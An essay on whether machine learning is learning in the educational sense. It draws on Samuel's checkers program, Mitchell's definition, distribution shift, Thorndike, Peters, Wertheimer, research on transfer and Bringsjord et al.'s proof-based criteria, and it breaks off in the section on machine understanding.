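# Can machines learn in the sense education gives the word, and can adaptive autonomous systems be trusted when the unexpected happens?

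## What is meant when a machine is said to learn?

Machine learning is a family of methods that set a program's internal numbers from data, or from trial and error, so that the program gets better at a task without anyone writing out the rules. Spam filters, translation programs, chatbots and driverless cars depend on it. Engineers borrowed the word "learning" from psychology and everyday speech, while teachers and philosophers of education have long used it for something more demanding. The difference may matter most in autonomous systems, which choose and carry out actions with little or no human direction at the time, because sooner or later they meet situations that nobody prepared them for.

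If a pupil plays checkers every day for a month, losing most games in the first week and winning most in the last, almost anyone would agree that the pupil has learned to play. People disagree about whether a program that improves in the same way has also learned. The philosopher of education Zdenko Kodelja (2019) describes this dispute in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?* Some machine learning experts hold that the program has learned. Others, including philosophers, reserve "real" learning for a learner who understands the matter and can justify believing it. Kodelja thinks both sides can be right because they mean different things by "learning".

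### The broad sense of the word

The widest definition in common use comes from experimental psychology. Kodelja quotes the philosopher D. W. Hamlyn's wording of it, in which learning covers "any modification of behaviour in an organism as the result of experience". By this standard, a dog that salivates at the sound of a bell has learned something, and so has a child who can recite the nine times table. If we replace "organism" with "system", a checkers program also qualifies.

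Psychologists have never agreed on this definition or any other. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite an earlier survey that listed more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. Much of the disagreement is about where the change has to happen. The psychologist Jan De Houwer places it in behaviour. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, he argued that different systems probably store information by different mechanisms, so defining learning by storage makes them hard to compare. Lövdén and colleagues object that a person may read a fact today and do nothing differently until somebody asks about it next year. They therefore define learning as a process in which a system takes in information from its environment and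 changes internally, so that its range of possible behaviour changes and it reacts differently to that information. This excludes injury, as well as growth and ageing where they happen without such information. They deliberately avoid the word "experience" because few people would grant that a computer experiences anything.

None of these definitions excludes machines, and Lövdén and colleagues wrote theirs to include them. If learning in the broad sense is any lasting change in behaviour or performance that results from experience, and "experience" means only exposure to data or events, then machines have been learning since the 1950s.

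### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, finished a checkers program that learned in 1955 and described it at length in 1959. Even without learning, the program played legal and fairly interesting checkers. It looked ahead, usually at least three moves, gave each position it reached a score, and worked backwards on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum:

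score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a number describing a feature of the board, such as how widely the pieces spread around a diagonal, and each w is the weight of that feature. Samuel tried two ways of using experience to improve on this.

Rote learning was the simpler method. The program saved the positions it met in play, together with the scores its look-ahead had produced. If it later looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score also came from a three-move look-ahead, it had in effect looked six moves ahead. It saved that result too, and a later game could extend the look-ahead to nine. Samuel had to add a sense of direction, because with two kings against one, every path led to a winning position and the program had no basis for choosing the short ones. He reduced each score slightly for every move between it and the current position,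 so that near wins scored higher than distant ones. He also added a kind of forgetting, which deleted positions that had gone unused for a long time.

With about 53,000 stored positions, the program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance. Its middle game hardly improved, because middle-game positions vary too much to recur often. Samuel estimated that the program would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve much there, and he rated it a better-than-average novice.

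His other method, generalisation, changed the weights instead of storing positions. Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta used the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha adjusted its weights as it played. At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had given the board one move earlier with the score from a new look-ahead. Samuel called the difference *delta*. The newer score was more reliable because it drew on positions further into the game. A positive delta meant that the old score had been too low, so the program shifted weight towards the features that had raised it and away from those that had lowered it. A negative delta had the opposite effect. Alpha used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and replaced those that proved uninformative. If Alpha won a game, Beta took over its weights. If Alpha collected three losses, the program set Alpha's largest weight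 to zero in case it was stuck with poor weights.

This version had almost the opposite strengths. It soon played a good middle game and won quickly once it was a piece ahead, but its openings were weak, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel concluded that rote storage helps most where the results of an action appear only much later or where the situation calls for a specialised technique, and that generalisation helps where there are too many situations to store.

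Neither method could change the goal. Samuel fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term himself. He noted that if he had reversed it, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would have made it better and better at losing its pieces.

### Mitchell's definition, with numbers

In *Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1997) gave the field its most widely quoted definition of learning. A program learns if its performance at a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with experience E. Mitchell used checkers as his example, and Samuel's first test series of generalisation supplies real figures for it. T is playing checkers, E is the games Alpha played against Beta, and P is, at first, the number of games Alpha won.

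| Games | Won by Alpha | Quality of play as Samuel reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 of 7 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 of 7 | steadily better, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 of 7 | "tricky but beatable" |
| 22–28 | 2 of 7 | close to a better-than-average player |

Measured by this P, Alpha improved from 43% to 86% and then fell to 29%. Yet the people who watched it thought that it kept getting better. The likely explanation is that its opponent, Beta, was improving too, because it inherited Alpha's weights after Alpha's wins. Samuel expected wins to become rarer as learning went on. Part of the swing was probably due to instability, which he also reported.

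A different P avoids the problem of a changing opponent. Samuel could run the program through published games between masters and count, over a whole game, how many legal moves it rated below the master's move (L) and how many above it (H). The measure is (L − H)/(L + H). A program that rated 150 alternatives below the masters' moves and 50 above them would score (150 − 50)/200, or 0.5. One that always rated the master's move highest would score 1, and one that rated moves at random would score about 0.

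So whether a program has learned, in Mitchell's sense, depends on a performance measure that someone has to choose. The definition also allows any method of improvement. A checkers program that improves by storing more positions meets it as well as a more sophisticated program does, and neither has to understand the game.

A definition even more widely used than Mitchell's describes machine learning as the field that gives computers "the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed". Writers routinely credit it to Samuel's 1959 paper, but Kodelja points out that the paper contains no such definition. Samuel made the more modest claim there that programming computers to learn from experience should eventually remove much of the labour of detailed programming.

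Samuel became more modest still in an unfinished epilogue to his checkers papers, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980). He reported that a later version with a more elaborate scoring scheme had looked promising until quite ordinary players found its limitations and led it into lines of play that it handled very badly. He called the program's progress "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the method. He observed that people also learn when experts explain their thinking, and he now thought it a serious omission that his program had never had such explanations.

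### Training, deployment and distribution shift

Present systems are far larger than Samuel's, but the core of their training still follows the same steps as his delta. The system makes a prediction, and the training method measures the error and adjusts the system's internal numbers.

Suppose a program learns to predict house prices by multiplying floor area by a single internal number, w, which starts at 2. The first house measures 1 unit (say, a hundred square metres) and sold for 3 units of money. The program predicts 2 × 1 = 2, which is 1 too low. The training rule adds a tenth of the error times the area to w, which becomes 2.1. The next house measures 2 units and sold for 6. The program predicts 4.2, an error of 1.8, so w rises by 0.1 × 1.8 × 2 to 2.46. With more such houses, w settles close to 3, although nobody wrote that ratio into the program. A large neural network, the type of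 program behind most current AI, has billions of such numbers, and the training procedure calculates which direction to change each one to reduce the error. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next fragment of a text, and the right answer is the fragment that actually comes next.

Shute, Fulwider and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning*, an encyclopedia article for educators, sort training into three main kinds:

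- *Supervised learning* uses examples with the correct answer attached, such as thousands of photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "dog".
- *Unsupervised learning* uses data without labels and looks for regularities. Their example is an algorithm that examines measurements of an airliner's parts for an accumulation of small deviations, each harmless alone.
- *Reinforcement learning* uses trial and error with rewards and penalties. A simulated car starts with random use of pedals and steering wheel, earns reward for progress towards its destination, and after a million or so failures gets there.

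Supervised learning has been likened to rote memorisation, and reinforcement learning to discovery learning. The comparison is loose, since a classifier that had only memorised its training photographs would be useless on a new one. Many current systems also combine several kinds of learning. For example, developers commonly train a chatbot first on plain text, then on worked examples, and then with rewards.

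After training comes deployment, when people put the system to use, usually with its numbers fixed. Shute and colleagues describe an exception, a smart watch whose speech recogniser keeps adjusting to its owner's voice. In either case, good performance depends on the world resembling the training data. A difference between the situations a system meets in use and those it trained on is called *distribution shift*. Shute and colleagues ask what happens when the cat-and-dog classifier, which can only answer "cat" or "dog", receives a picture of a rabbit. They expect its confidence to be low, but nothing guarantees it. In the usual design the two probabilities must add up to 100%, however little the picture resembles either animal, and a rabbit that shares a few telling features with the cats can be classified as a cat with near certainty. A costlier case is a program for predicting share prices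 whose training data include no war or natural disaster.

Learning during use does not automatically fix this. *Taking Turing by surprise?* (Delacroix, 2018) describes a known problem with methods that update a probability estimate after each observation. The estimate grows more certain at every step, however odd the observation, until new evidence barely changes it. In a running average, for example, the tenth observation moves the average a tenth of the way towards the new value, but the ten-thousandth moves it only a ten-thousandth of the way. If the world changes then, the system will take a very long time to adjust. Samuel had met a version of this problem. He wanted recent games to be able to outweigh old ones, so his program never treated an average as based on more than 256 cases.

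### Turing's child machine

The comparison between training and schooling is older than any of these systems. Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician, considered how to build a machine that could pass for a human being in written conversation. He estimated that about sixty people, programming at his own rate, would need fifty years to write such a program by hand. He proposed a quicker method, which was to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the starting program would be easy to write. If one child machine learned poorly, the experimenter would alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter doing the selecting.

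Turing proposed to do part of the teaching by reward and punishment, which he defined without reference to feelings. A punishment signal makes whatever shortly preceded it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes it more likely. This is close to what engineers now call reinforcement learning. Turing thought it could be only a part of education, because the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing. The machine therefore also needed what he called "unemotional" channels, through which a teacher could give it statements and orders in a language. If the teacher told the machine to do its homework, and it already held that whatever the teacher says is true, it would infer that it should do its homework,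 and its construction would then make it start. Samuel came to regret not having roughly this kind of channel. Turing did try to teach a simple child machine, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

He also saw that a builder who teaches a machine instead of programming it gives up some understanding and certainty. The teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", even if he can predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, and learned processes do not guarantee a result. He did not think that writing better rules would solve this problem. Elsewhere in the same paper he imagined a faulty traffic light that shows red and green together. A driver may decide it is safest to stop, but stopping may cause difficulty later, and he agreed that rules of conduct for every eventuality appear to be impossible.

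Two questions remain. One is whether the changes that training makes in a machine are learning in the educational sense, which requires understanding and grounds as well as better performance. The other is whether the answer affects how far people can rely on the machine when it is at the faulty traffic light with nobody to ask.

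## What does education ask of learning beyond changed behaviour?

In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in small wooden crates, one at a time, with food outside. One crate opened when the cat clawed a loop at the front. In the broad sense of the word, cat number 12 learned to escape from it. The cat took 160 seconds to get out the first time, then 30, 90, 60 and 15, and never more than 10 from its sixteenth trial onwards.

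Thorndike wanted to know whether any reasoning lay behind results like this. Other writers had collected stories of cats that worked out how to open a latched door, and he suspected that accident could explain them. He argued that if a cat had understood what the loop did, its times should have dropped suddenly and stayed low, but they fell gradually except where the act was very simple. In a harder crate with a thumb latch, one cat escaped six times but failed on seven other trials, the last of which lasted an hour. Thorndike also released some cats whenever they licked themselves, which has nothing to do with opening doors. They learned that as well, and the lick slowly shrank to a quick turn of the head.

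He explained this with his Law of Effect, which says that a satisfying result strengthens the link between a situation and what the animal has just done in it. Hugo (2026), in *The feedback box*, an article on what makes feedback educational, calls the claim radical because it accounted for learning without reference to understanding, reasoning or consciousness. Turing's reward and punishment signals rest on the same principle. The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler later objected that the crates gave the cats little to understand, since the cats could not see how the mechanism worked. That is a fair objection to the conclusion that cats never reason, but it does not affect the more important result that an animal can cut its escape time from 160 seconds to 7 without understanding why its actions work.

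### Learning as coming to know

D. W. Hamlyn, who supplied the best-known wording of the broad definition, thought it suited animals better than people. According to Kodelja, Hamlyn argued that learning must at least involve gaining knowledge through experience, and that a change in behaviour is due to learning only if it results from that knowledge. Conditioning changes behaviour by reward or repeated pairing, and the animal need not come to know anything, so Hamlyn concluded that "being conditioned is not a form of learning".

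The conclusion follows, but a psychologist who defines learning by behaviour will reject the first premise. Hamlyn supports it by arguing that human learning involves some understanding even at the lowest level. A child who recites the nine times table by rote still knows that these are numbers and that the teacher wants them in order, whereas cat number 12 did not have to know that anyone had set it a task.

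In 1965 the American philosopher Israel Scheffler analysed how learning, believing and knowing are related. In his analysis, someone who learns that something is so comes to believe it. If the belief is true, they also come to know it in a weak sense. Knowing it in the strong sense requires adequate evidence as well. Suppose one pupil learns from a faulty book that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A second learns from a list of answers that it is Canberra. A third also learns that it is Canberra, and can add that the federal parliament sits there. All three have acquired a belief, and the second and third pupils' belief is true, but only the third has much evidence to offer a classmate who insists on Sydney.

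The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Philosophy of Learning*, denies that the first pupil has learned anything, because nobody can learn what is false. His view fits ordinary English, but teachers need a word for what happened to that pupil, who paid attention and remembered the lesson. They can say "learned", as Scheffler does. Both philosophers agree that the pupil does not know the capital of Australia.

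Even a true belief supported by evidence may not be enough for knowledge. If a pupil reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, the pupil has a decent reason for the belief, but it is true by luck. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what to add to the definition of knowledge, but they rarely dispute that a knower needs some connection between the belief and what makes it true.

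Much of what people learn is skill rather than belief. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something, such as swim or argue. He reasoned that skill cannot consist in consulting facts. Suppose acting intelligently always required considering a rule first. A person could consider the rule well or badly, and considering it well would require considering another rule, and so on without end. So a person must be able to do some things well without first considering a rule.

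Thorndike's cats also became able to do something, but Ryle distinguished skill from habit. In a habit, each performance copies the last, whereas in a skill "one performance is modified by its predecessors", and the person is still learning while doing it. His example was a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and a high wind, who watches where he puts his feet, tests doubtful holds and is ready for emergencies. Someone who had only drilled the movements would be in trouble if a stone came loose.

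### Training and education

R. S. Peters, who dominated British philosophy of education in the 1960s and 1970s, used "education" as a term of approval that applies only when teaching and learning meet certain conditions. In Hugo's account of these conditions, the learner must know what he is doing and be conscious of something he is trying to master. The teaching must not rely on coercion, manipulation or indoctrination. It must give the learner the "reason why" of things as well as train him to perform, and what he learns should affect how he judges and sees other matters. Teachers may use rewards and punishments as aids, but they cannot base education on them, because a reward has no internal connection with the thing learned.

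Peters illustrated the difference with the Spartans. They knew how to fight, they knew right from wrong by their own code, and they had enough traditional lore to manage as long as they stayed in Sparta. He would call them militarily and morally trained but not educated, because nobody had encouraged them to grasp the principles behind the code. His remark about staying in Sparta describes what engineers now call distribution shift.

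Hugo uses Peters's conditions to ask whether feedback merely marks an action as right or wrong or shows the learner why. His examples include a wooden block from the Montessori schools, with ten holes of different sizes and a cylinder to fit each. If a child puts a cylinder in the wrong hole, it sticks out or rattles, or a later cylinder has no hole left that fits. The child gets no points or sweets, but can see that this cylinder is too wide for that hole, and eventually no longer needs the block. A rat that presses a lever for food also gets a signal, but Hugo says it cannot explain why pressing works or decide on reflection that lever-pressing is not worthwhile.

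Peters's account also supports self-direction as an aim. *Operant Conditioning in Education*, an article that cites him, describes educated people as having reached some autonomy in important matters through what they know and understand. They can see the options open to them and choose among them, which is much more than working on a task unsupervised.

### The pupils and the parallelogram

The best-known classroom example of the difference between following a rule and understanding it comes from Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, the school that studied how people grasp things as organised wholes. In *Productive Thinking* (1945), he describes visiting a class that was learning to find the area of a parallelogram. The teacher had shown the pupils how to drop perpendiculars from the two upper corners and extend the base to meet them, and had proved that the area equals base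 times height. The pupils solved several exercises correctly. Wertheimer then drew a parallelogram in a different position.

A parallelogram with sides of 5 and 2 units and a height of 1.2, lying on a long side, shows what went wrong. A perpendicular from one upper corner meets the base 1.6 units from its end and cuts off a triangle 1.6 wide and 1.2 high. At the other end, the slanting side overhangs the base and leaves a gap of the same size and shape. The perpendiculars are there to mark out the triangle that has to move into this gap to make a rectangle measuring 5 by 1.2, with an area of 6.

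When the same figure stands on a short side, its base is 2 and its height is 3, so the rule still gives 6. But the figure now leans so far that the perpendiculars from both upper corners miss the base, the nearer one landing 2 units beyond its end. Drawing the usual lines no longer gives a pupil a neat triangle to cut off. Some of Wertheimer's pupils drew them anyway and were bewildered. Others protested that they had not been taught this yet, and a few turned the paper round.

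Someone who knows why the method works can find the area in several ways. For example, they can turn the paper, or they can draw the smallest upright rectangle that contains the tilted figure, 6 units wide and 3 high, and subtract the two triangles left over. Each triangle has an area of half of 4 × 3, or 6, so the parallelogram's area is 18 − 12 = 6. The rule still held for the tilted figure, but the pupils could not tell which features of the practised drawing mattered to the rule and which were just how the teacher had happened to draw it.

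Wertheimer contrasted them with a girl of five and a half who knew how to find the area of a rectangle but had never seen the rule for a parallelogram. She looked at a paper parallelogram for a while, pointed to one slanting end and then the other, saying they were no good, and asked for scissors. She cut off one end and fitted it against the other.

His son, the psychologist Michael Wertheimer (1996), in *A Contemporary Perspective on the Psychology of Productive Thinking*, describes what she did as moving from a confused view of a problem to one in which each part has a clear role in the whole. He lists school drill among the things that get in the way. The parallelogram story is only an observation of a class and a few children, without counts or a control group. The National Academies' review chapter *Learning and Transfer* describes an early experiment on the same point that did compare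 groups. Two groups of children practised throwing darts at a target under 12 inches of water, where light bends and the target is not quite where it seems to be. Only one group had heard an explanation of this bending. Both groups did equally well in practice, but when the experimenters reduced the water to 4 inches, the children who had heard the explanation did much better.

Pupils still have trouble with rotated figures. In an Indian study by the assessment organisation Ei, about 70% of pupils in the sixth year of school failed to recognise a rotated square as a square. That is only one test question, but a pupil who has not separated what defines a square from how it is usually drawn will find much of geometry baffling.

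### Learners who revise what they know

Wertheimer's girl did something to the problem, while the class waited for a method. Several theories of learning make this sort of activity central.

The American philosopher John Dewey thought people learn from an experience only when they connect what they did with what happened as a result. A child who puts a finger in a flame gets burnt, but learns from it only by connecting the movement with the pain, so that a flame now means a burn. When the connection is not obvious, people have to reflect, which Dewey defined as considering a belief carefully "in the light of the grounds that support it" and of what follows from it. He broke reflection into steps: a person meets a difficulty, works out what it is, thinks of a possible solution, reasons out what would follow if it were right, and tests it by observation or experiment. Thorndike's cats met the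 difficulty and hit on solutions without working out what the difficulty was, thinking of a possible solution or reasoning out what would follow from it.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied how children reorganise what they already know. He poured water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one while a child watched. Children of four or five typically say there is now more water, because it comes up higher. A few years later, they say the amount has not changed, because nobody added any, you could pour it back, and the new glass is taller but also thinner. Piaget distinguished *assimilation*, in which a child fits a new event into an existing way of thinking, from *accommodation*, in which the way of thinking has to change because the event does not fit.

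In 1961 the Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund tested whether the reasons behind a belief matter. Some children had learned from repeated weighings on a balance that a lump of clay keeps its weight when it changes shape. Others had come to the same belief without training. Smedslund then secretly removed a bit of clay while reshaping the lump, so that the balance contradicted the belief. The children he had trained gave it up readily, while about half of the others kept it and suspected that some clay was missing. The evidence is thin, since the study had barely two dozen children, but it shows how two learners can give the same answers until something unexpected happens.

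The anthropologist Gregory Bateson sorted learning into levels, each of which is a change in the level below:

- *Zero learning* is a fixed response to a signal. A worker hears the factory whistle and knows that it is noon.
- *Learning I* is a change in the response through the correction of errors. Cat number 12 did this.
- *Learning II* is a change in how Learning I goes. The learner gets better at learning, or comes to choose from a different set of alternatives.
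- *Learning III* is a change in the habits acquired through Learning II. Bateson thought that it was rare even in people, and looked for it in psychotherapy and religious conversion.

Thorndike had already seen something like Learning II. After escaping from six or eight crates, his cats clawed more at loose objects, wasted less effort on squeezing and biting, and paid more attention to what they were doing, so they mastered new crates faster. He thought the change in attention could properly count as a change in their degree of intelligence.

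Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, drew a related distinction in the 1970s between single-loop and double-loop learning. Their standard illustration is a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit (20 °C), which turns the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. This is single-loop learning because the device detects and corrects errors without changing its target. A thermostat that could also evaluate whether 68 degrees was a sensible setting, and change it if not, would be capable of double-loop learning. Argyris described a corporation that lost more than $100 million on a product, although at least five employees had known for six years that it was a failure. Everyone kept working on the product's problems, and nobody managed to get the company to reconsider its decision to make it.

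The thermostat is a slightly poor example of single-loop learning, because switching the heat on changes nothing in it permanently. Bateson would have called that zero learning. Samuel's checkers program is a better example, since it revised its weights after every error but had no way to evaluate whether keeping its pieces was the right goal.

### How often people fail to transfer what they learn

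Even people with a proper education often fail to carry what they know from one situation to another. Around 1900, schools justified Latin on the grounds that it strengthened the mind in general. Thorndike was among the first to test such beliefs, and he found that people seemed to learn much more specific things. The National Academies chapter describes a later case, a student who practised memorising strings of digits for over a year. He went from about seven digits to more than 70, largely by treating them as running times for famous races. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember only about seven.

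Psychologists call transfer *near* when the new task closely resembles the old one and *far* when it does not. The classic experiments on far transfer used a medical puzzle in which a doctor must use rays to destroy a tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would do nothing. The answer is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak had people read a story before they tried the puzzle, about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads to arrive together.

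According to the summary of these experiments in Pedone et al. (2001), about 10% of people solved the puzzle without the story and about 30% after reading it. When the experimenters then suggested using the story, roughly another 50% solved it. These people had everything they needed in memory and could use it, but had not thought to. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that, among people who had read two such stories and written down what the stories had in common, those whose descriptions contained more of the shared principle were more likely to solve the new problem. That fits Wertheimer's view that transfer depends on seeing the structure.

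Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, found something similar with sums that children do every day rather than artificial puzzles. In Kolkata and Delhi, researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities of two goods, such as 800 grams of potatoes and 1.4 kilograms of onions, from children who worked in markets, and paid with a large note. The children had to work out each price, the total and the change, and nearly all did it in their heads. The researchers then gave them school arithmetic. In Delhi they also used a pretend market to test pupils of the same age who had hardly ever sold anything.

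| Task in Delhi | Market children correct | School children correct |
|---|---|---|
| Total for a sale, real or pretend (three sales) | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Spoken problems about imaginary sales (average) | 76% | 96% |
| Written division, as in school | 15% | 56% |

The school children could use pen and paper and take as long as they liked. More than a third of the market children solved one applied problem, but only 1% of the school children did. The two groups differed in other ways, including about a year of schooling, so the comparison is rough. The gap within each group is harder to explain away. The researchers ruled out simple memorising, help from others and financial incentives as explanations for the market children's skill. Those children also did steadily worse as the imaginary sales became less like their own. When the sales involved their own goods, 96% were right at the usual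 price and 88% at a new price, but only 61% were right with two goods priced in an unfamiliar way.

Attempts to train the mind in general have worked no better than studying Latin. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, pooled studies of memory exercises, video games, music and chess, with 21,968 participants in all. Training improved performance on tasks similar to those practised (near transfer). The effect on dissimilar tasks (far transfer) was initially about an eighth of a standard deviation, but it fell to zero once they corrected for unpublished failures and counted only studies whose comparison group had also done an engaging activity.

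Teaching with more content sometimes does help students in other subjects. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, analyse a trial in 30 American schools. Children who followed a three-year reading programme built around science and social studies also did better in mathematics 14 months after it ended. Better reading explained about half of the gain. The mathematics tests consisted mostly of word problems, so the two subjects may have been closer than they appear.

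Experience can also make people worse at solving problems. Abraham Luchins, a student of Wertheimer's, asked people to measure out water with three jars. In the first several problems, the only practical method was to fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third twice. He then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. People new to the task mostly subtracted 3 from 23, while those who had done the earlier problems tended to use the longer method, 49 − 23 − 3 − 3.

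### Routine and adaptive experts

Even experts differ in how they cope with change. In the 1980s, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki noticed that some recognised experts reliably solved problems with familiar procedures, while a few could also invent new ones. As Global Cognition recounts, they called the first *routine expertise* and the second *adaptive expertise*. A routine expert in sushi follows the recipe perfectly every time, while an adaptive expert knows what each step does to the rice or fish and can work out what to change when the usual ingredient is missing. The Civic Intelligence wiki's *Adaptive expertise* quotes a later description of adaptive experts as people who also "continually question their current level of expertise", which brings them close to double-loop learning.

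Routine experts can be as skilled as adaptive experts, and while conditions stay the same, they may be faster and make fewer mistakes. Hatano and Inagaki thought that adaptive expertise grows where the work varies, where people can experiment because little depends on the result, and where those around them value understanding over quick output. Cooks who are punished for every spoiled dish, for example, will tend to stick to the recipe.

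### Four criteria

These accounts suggest four things that education asks of learning beyond changed behaviour. The list is our own summary, and not all of these authors would accept every item.

| Criterion | What the learner must be able to do | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | See why a method or fact holds, and which features of a case matter to it | Hamlyn, Peters, Wertheimer, Piaget |
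| Grounds | Have reasons or evidence that connect the belief or method with what makes it right | Scheffler, Dewey |
| Transfer | Use what was learned in a different kind of situation | Wertheimer, Hatano and Inagaki, research on transfer |
| Self-direction | Take part in setting, checking and revising what to learn and to what end | Peters, Dewey, Bateson, Argyris and Schön |

Learning in the educational sense is then coming to know or be able to do something with understanding and grounds, so that the learner can use it in new cases and revise it. A learner can meet some of these criteria without the others, though they are easy to confuse because good teaching aims at all of them. Wertheimer's pupils had heard a proof of their rule, which is as good a ground as mathematics offers, but did not understand it well enough to turn the paper. Most of Gick and Holyoak's readers presumably understood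 the general's plan but did not apply it to a new problem without a hint. A keen student may spend years independently studying a theory for which there is no evidence.

They are also hard to test. Understanding is the hardest because nobody can observe it directly. Teachers infer it from explanations and performance on new cases, but Wittgenstein pointed out that any finite run of correct answers fits more than one rule. Transfer is the easiest to measure, since it only requires changing the task and seeing how the learner does.

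### Is this too much to ask?

The obvious objection to such a demanding concept is that it excludes most learning. Three-month-old babies learn to kick when a ribbon ties their foot to a mobile, and they remember it days later, but they cannot give grounds for kicking. Native speakers of English say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", but few could say why. Kodelja observes that philosophers who refuse to call conditioning learning go against nearly all scientific and philosophical usage. He would also grant that machines learn, though so far only at the level of animals and the lower forms of human learning. An even stricter definition he discusses, from Bringsjord and colleagues, requires a learner of a mathematical function to prove that its answers are correct, which would exclude most people who can multiply.

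Part of this complaint is about the word "learning", and distinguishing two senses of the word answers that part. We can accept that the baby, the cat and the native speaker all learn in the broad sense. Peters came to accept that people also use "education" more widely than he had allowed, for almost any upbringing, and that his conditions described the ideal of an educated person.

More awkwardly, animals sometimes seem to meet parts of the demanding standard. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made the pellets unpleasant by following them with a drug that caused nausea. Back at the lever, with no pellets on offer, the rats pressed less. That is hard to explain if training had taught them only a movement. The rats seem to have known what the pressing was for, at least until very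 long training turned it into a habit. Bateson told of a porpoise in Hawaii whose trainers rewarded only behaviour that they had not rewarded before. For fourteen sessions, she mostly repeated old tricks. Before the fifteenth she became very excited, and she then performed eight conspicuous acts, four of which nobody had ever seen in her species. It is reasonable to say that she had grasped that she had to do something new, though this was only one porpoise and the trainers had to make exceptions to their own rules to keep her working.

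These cases suggest that the criteria can be met to different degrees, and that they apply to particular pieces of learning rather than to learners as a whole. Learners also need not be able to put their grounds into words. Ryle's mountaineer may be unable to lecture on ice, but he tests a hold before he trusts it, so his confidence depends on the state of the rock.

The human failures limit how strictly anyone can apply the standard to machines. If a program does well on one kind of problem and badly on a reworded version, that is a reason to doubt that it understood. But the market children of Kolkata did the same, and they certainly knew some arithmetic. Anyone who raises the standard each time a machine reaches it will also never find a machine that learns. Kodelja cites the remark that people stopped treating victory at chess as a sign of intelligence in 1997, when the computer Deep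 Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

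## Do machines understand what they learn, and have they grounds for it?

In 2018 Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Shreya Banerjee and John Hummel argued that machine-learning machines do not learn. Their chapter, *Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?*, appeared in Müller's *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*. They held that teachers have known since Euclid what it takes to learn a piece of mathematics, and that no trained program has done it. Their standard covers understanding and grounds, and it is exact enough to test on an example.

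### A definition with three conditions

They take what is learned to be a function, meaning a rule that assigns a whole number to every whole number. An agent has really learned a function only if

1. it understands the definition of the function,
2. it can produce the right value for every input, and
3. it can prove that these values are right.

"Can" is used as in the theory of computation, where time and storage are unlimited. The paper acknowledges that "understands" is a notorious word, so it replaces the first condition with a test. The agent must correctly answer questions about the definition and support each answer with a proof that the agent itself has discovered and expressed. The paper holds that nobody has ever had another way of telling who understands mathematics. It claims only that the conditions are necessary, so an agent that meets all three might still fall short in some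 other way.

The function that adds up the first n odd numbers starts with the values 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 16. An engineer might fit a neural network to its first ten values. A common type of network can only produce graphs made of straight pieces, and the simplest such graph that fits these examples joins each point to the next. Beyond the tenth point, the graph continues in the direction of its last piece, rising by 19 at every step.

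| n | Sum of the first n odd numbers | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 11 | 121 | 119 |
| 20 | 400 | 290 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,810 |

A pupil who has learned the function knows that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², and can prove it. The rule holds for n = 1. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the rule holds for the next n too, and therefore for every n. She may also be able to show why with a drawing. To turn a square of 3 by 3 dots into one of 4 by 4, she adds three dots along one side, three along an adjacent side and one in the corner, which makes seven, the fourth odd number. If the teacher asks whether the sum can ever be a prime number, she can say no, because it is always n times n.

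The network fails the second condition at n = 11. A better design would fix that: if the engineer builds in a unit that multiplies the input by itself, training can settle on exactly n², and the network will be right for any number the computer can hold. But it will still have no proof, and it cannot answer the question about primes, because it outputs only the value of the function. The paper's argument relies more on these limits than on wrong answers.

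They divide the argument into two cases. Some functions are ones no computer can compute, and no machine can learn those. They believe that people can learn some of them, which is a minority view. For all other functions, they rely on textbook accounts of machine learning, which require correct outputs in the long run and never mention proofs. They conclude from this that machine learning is not real learning.

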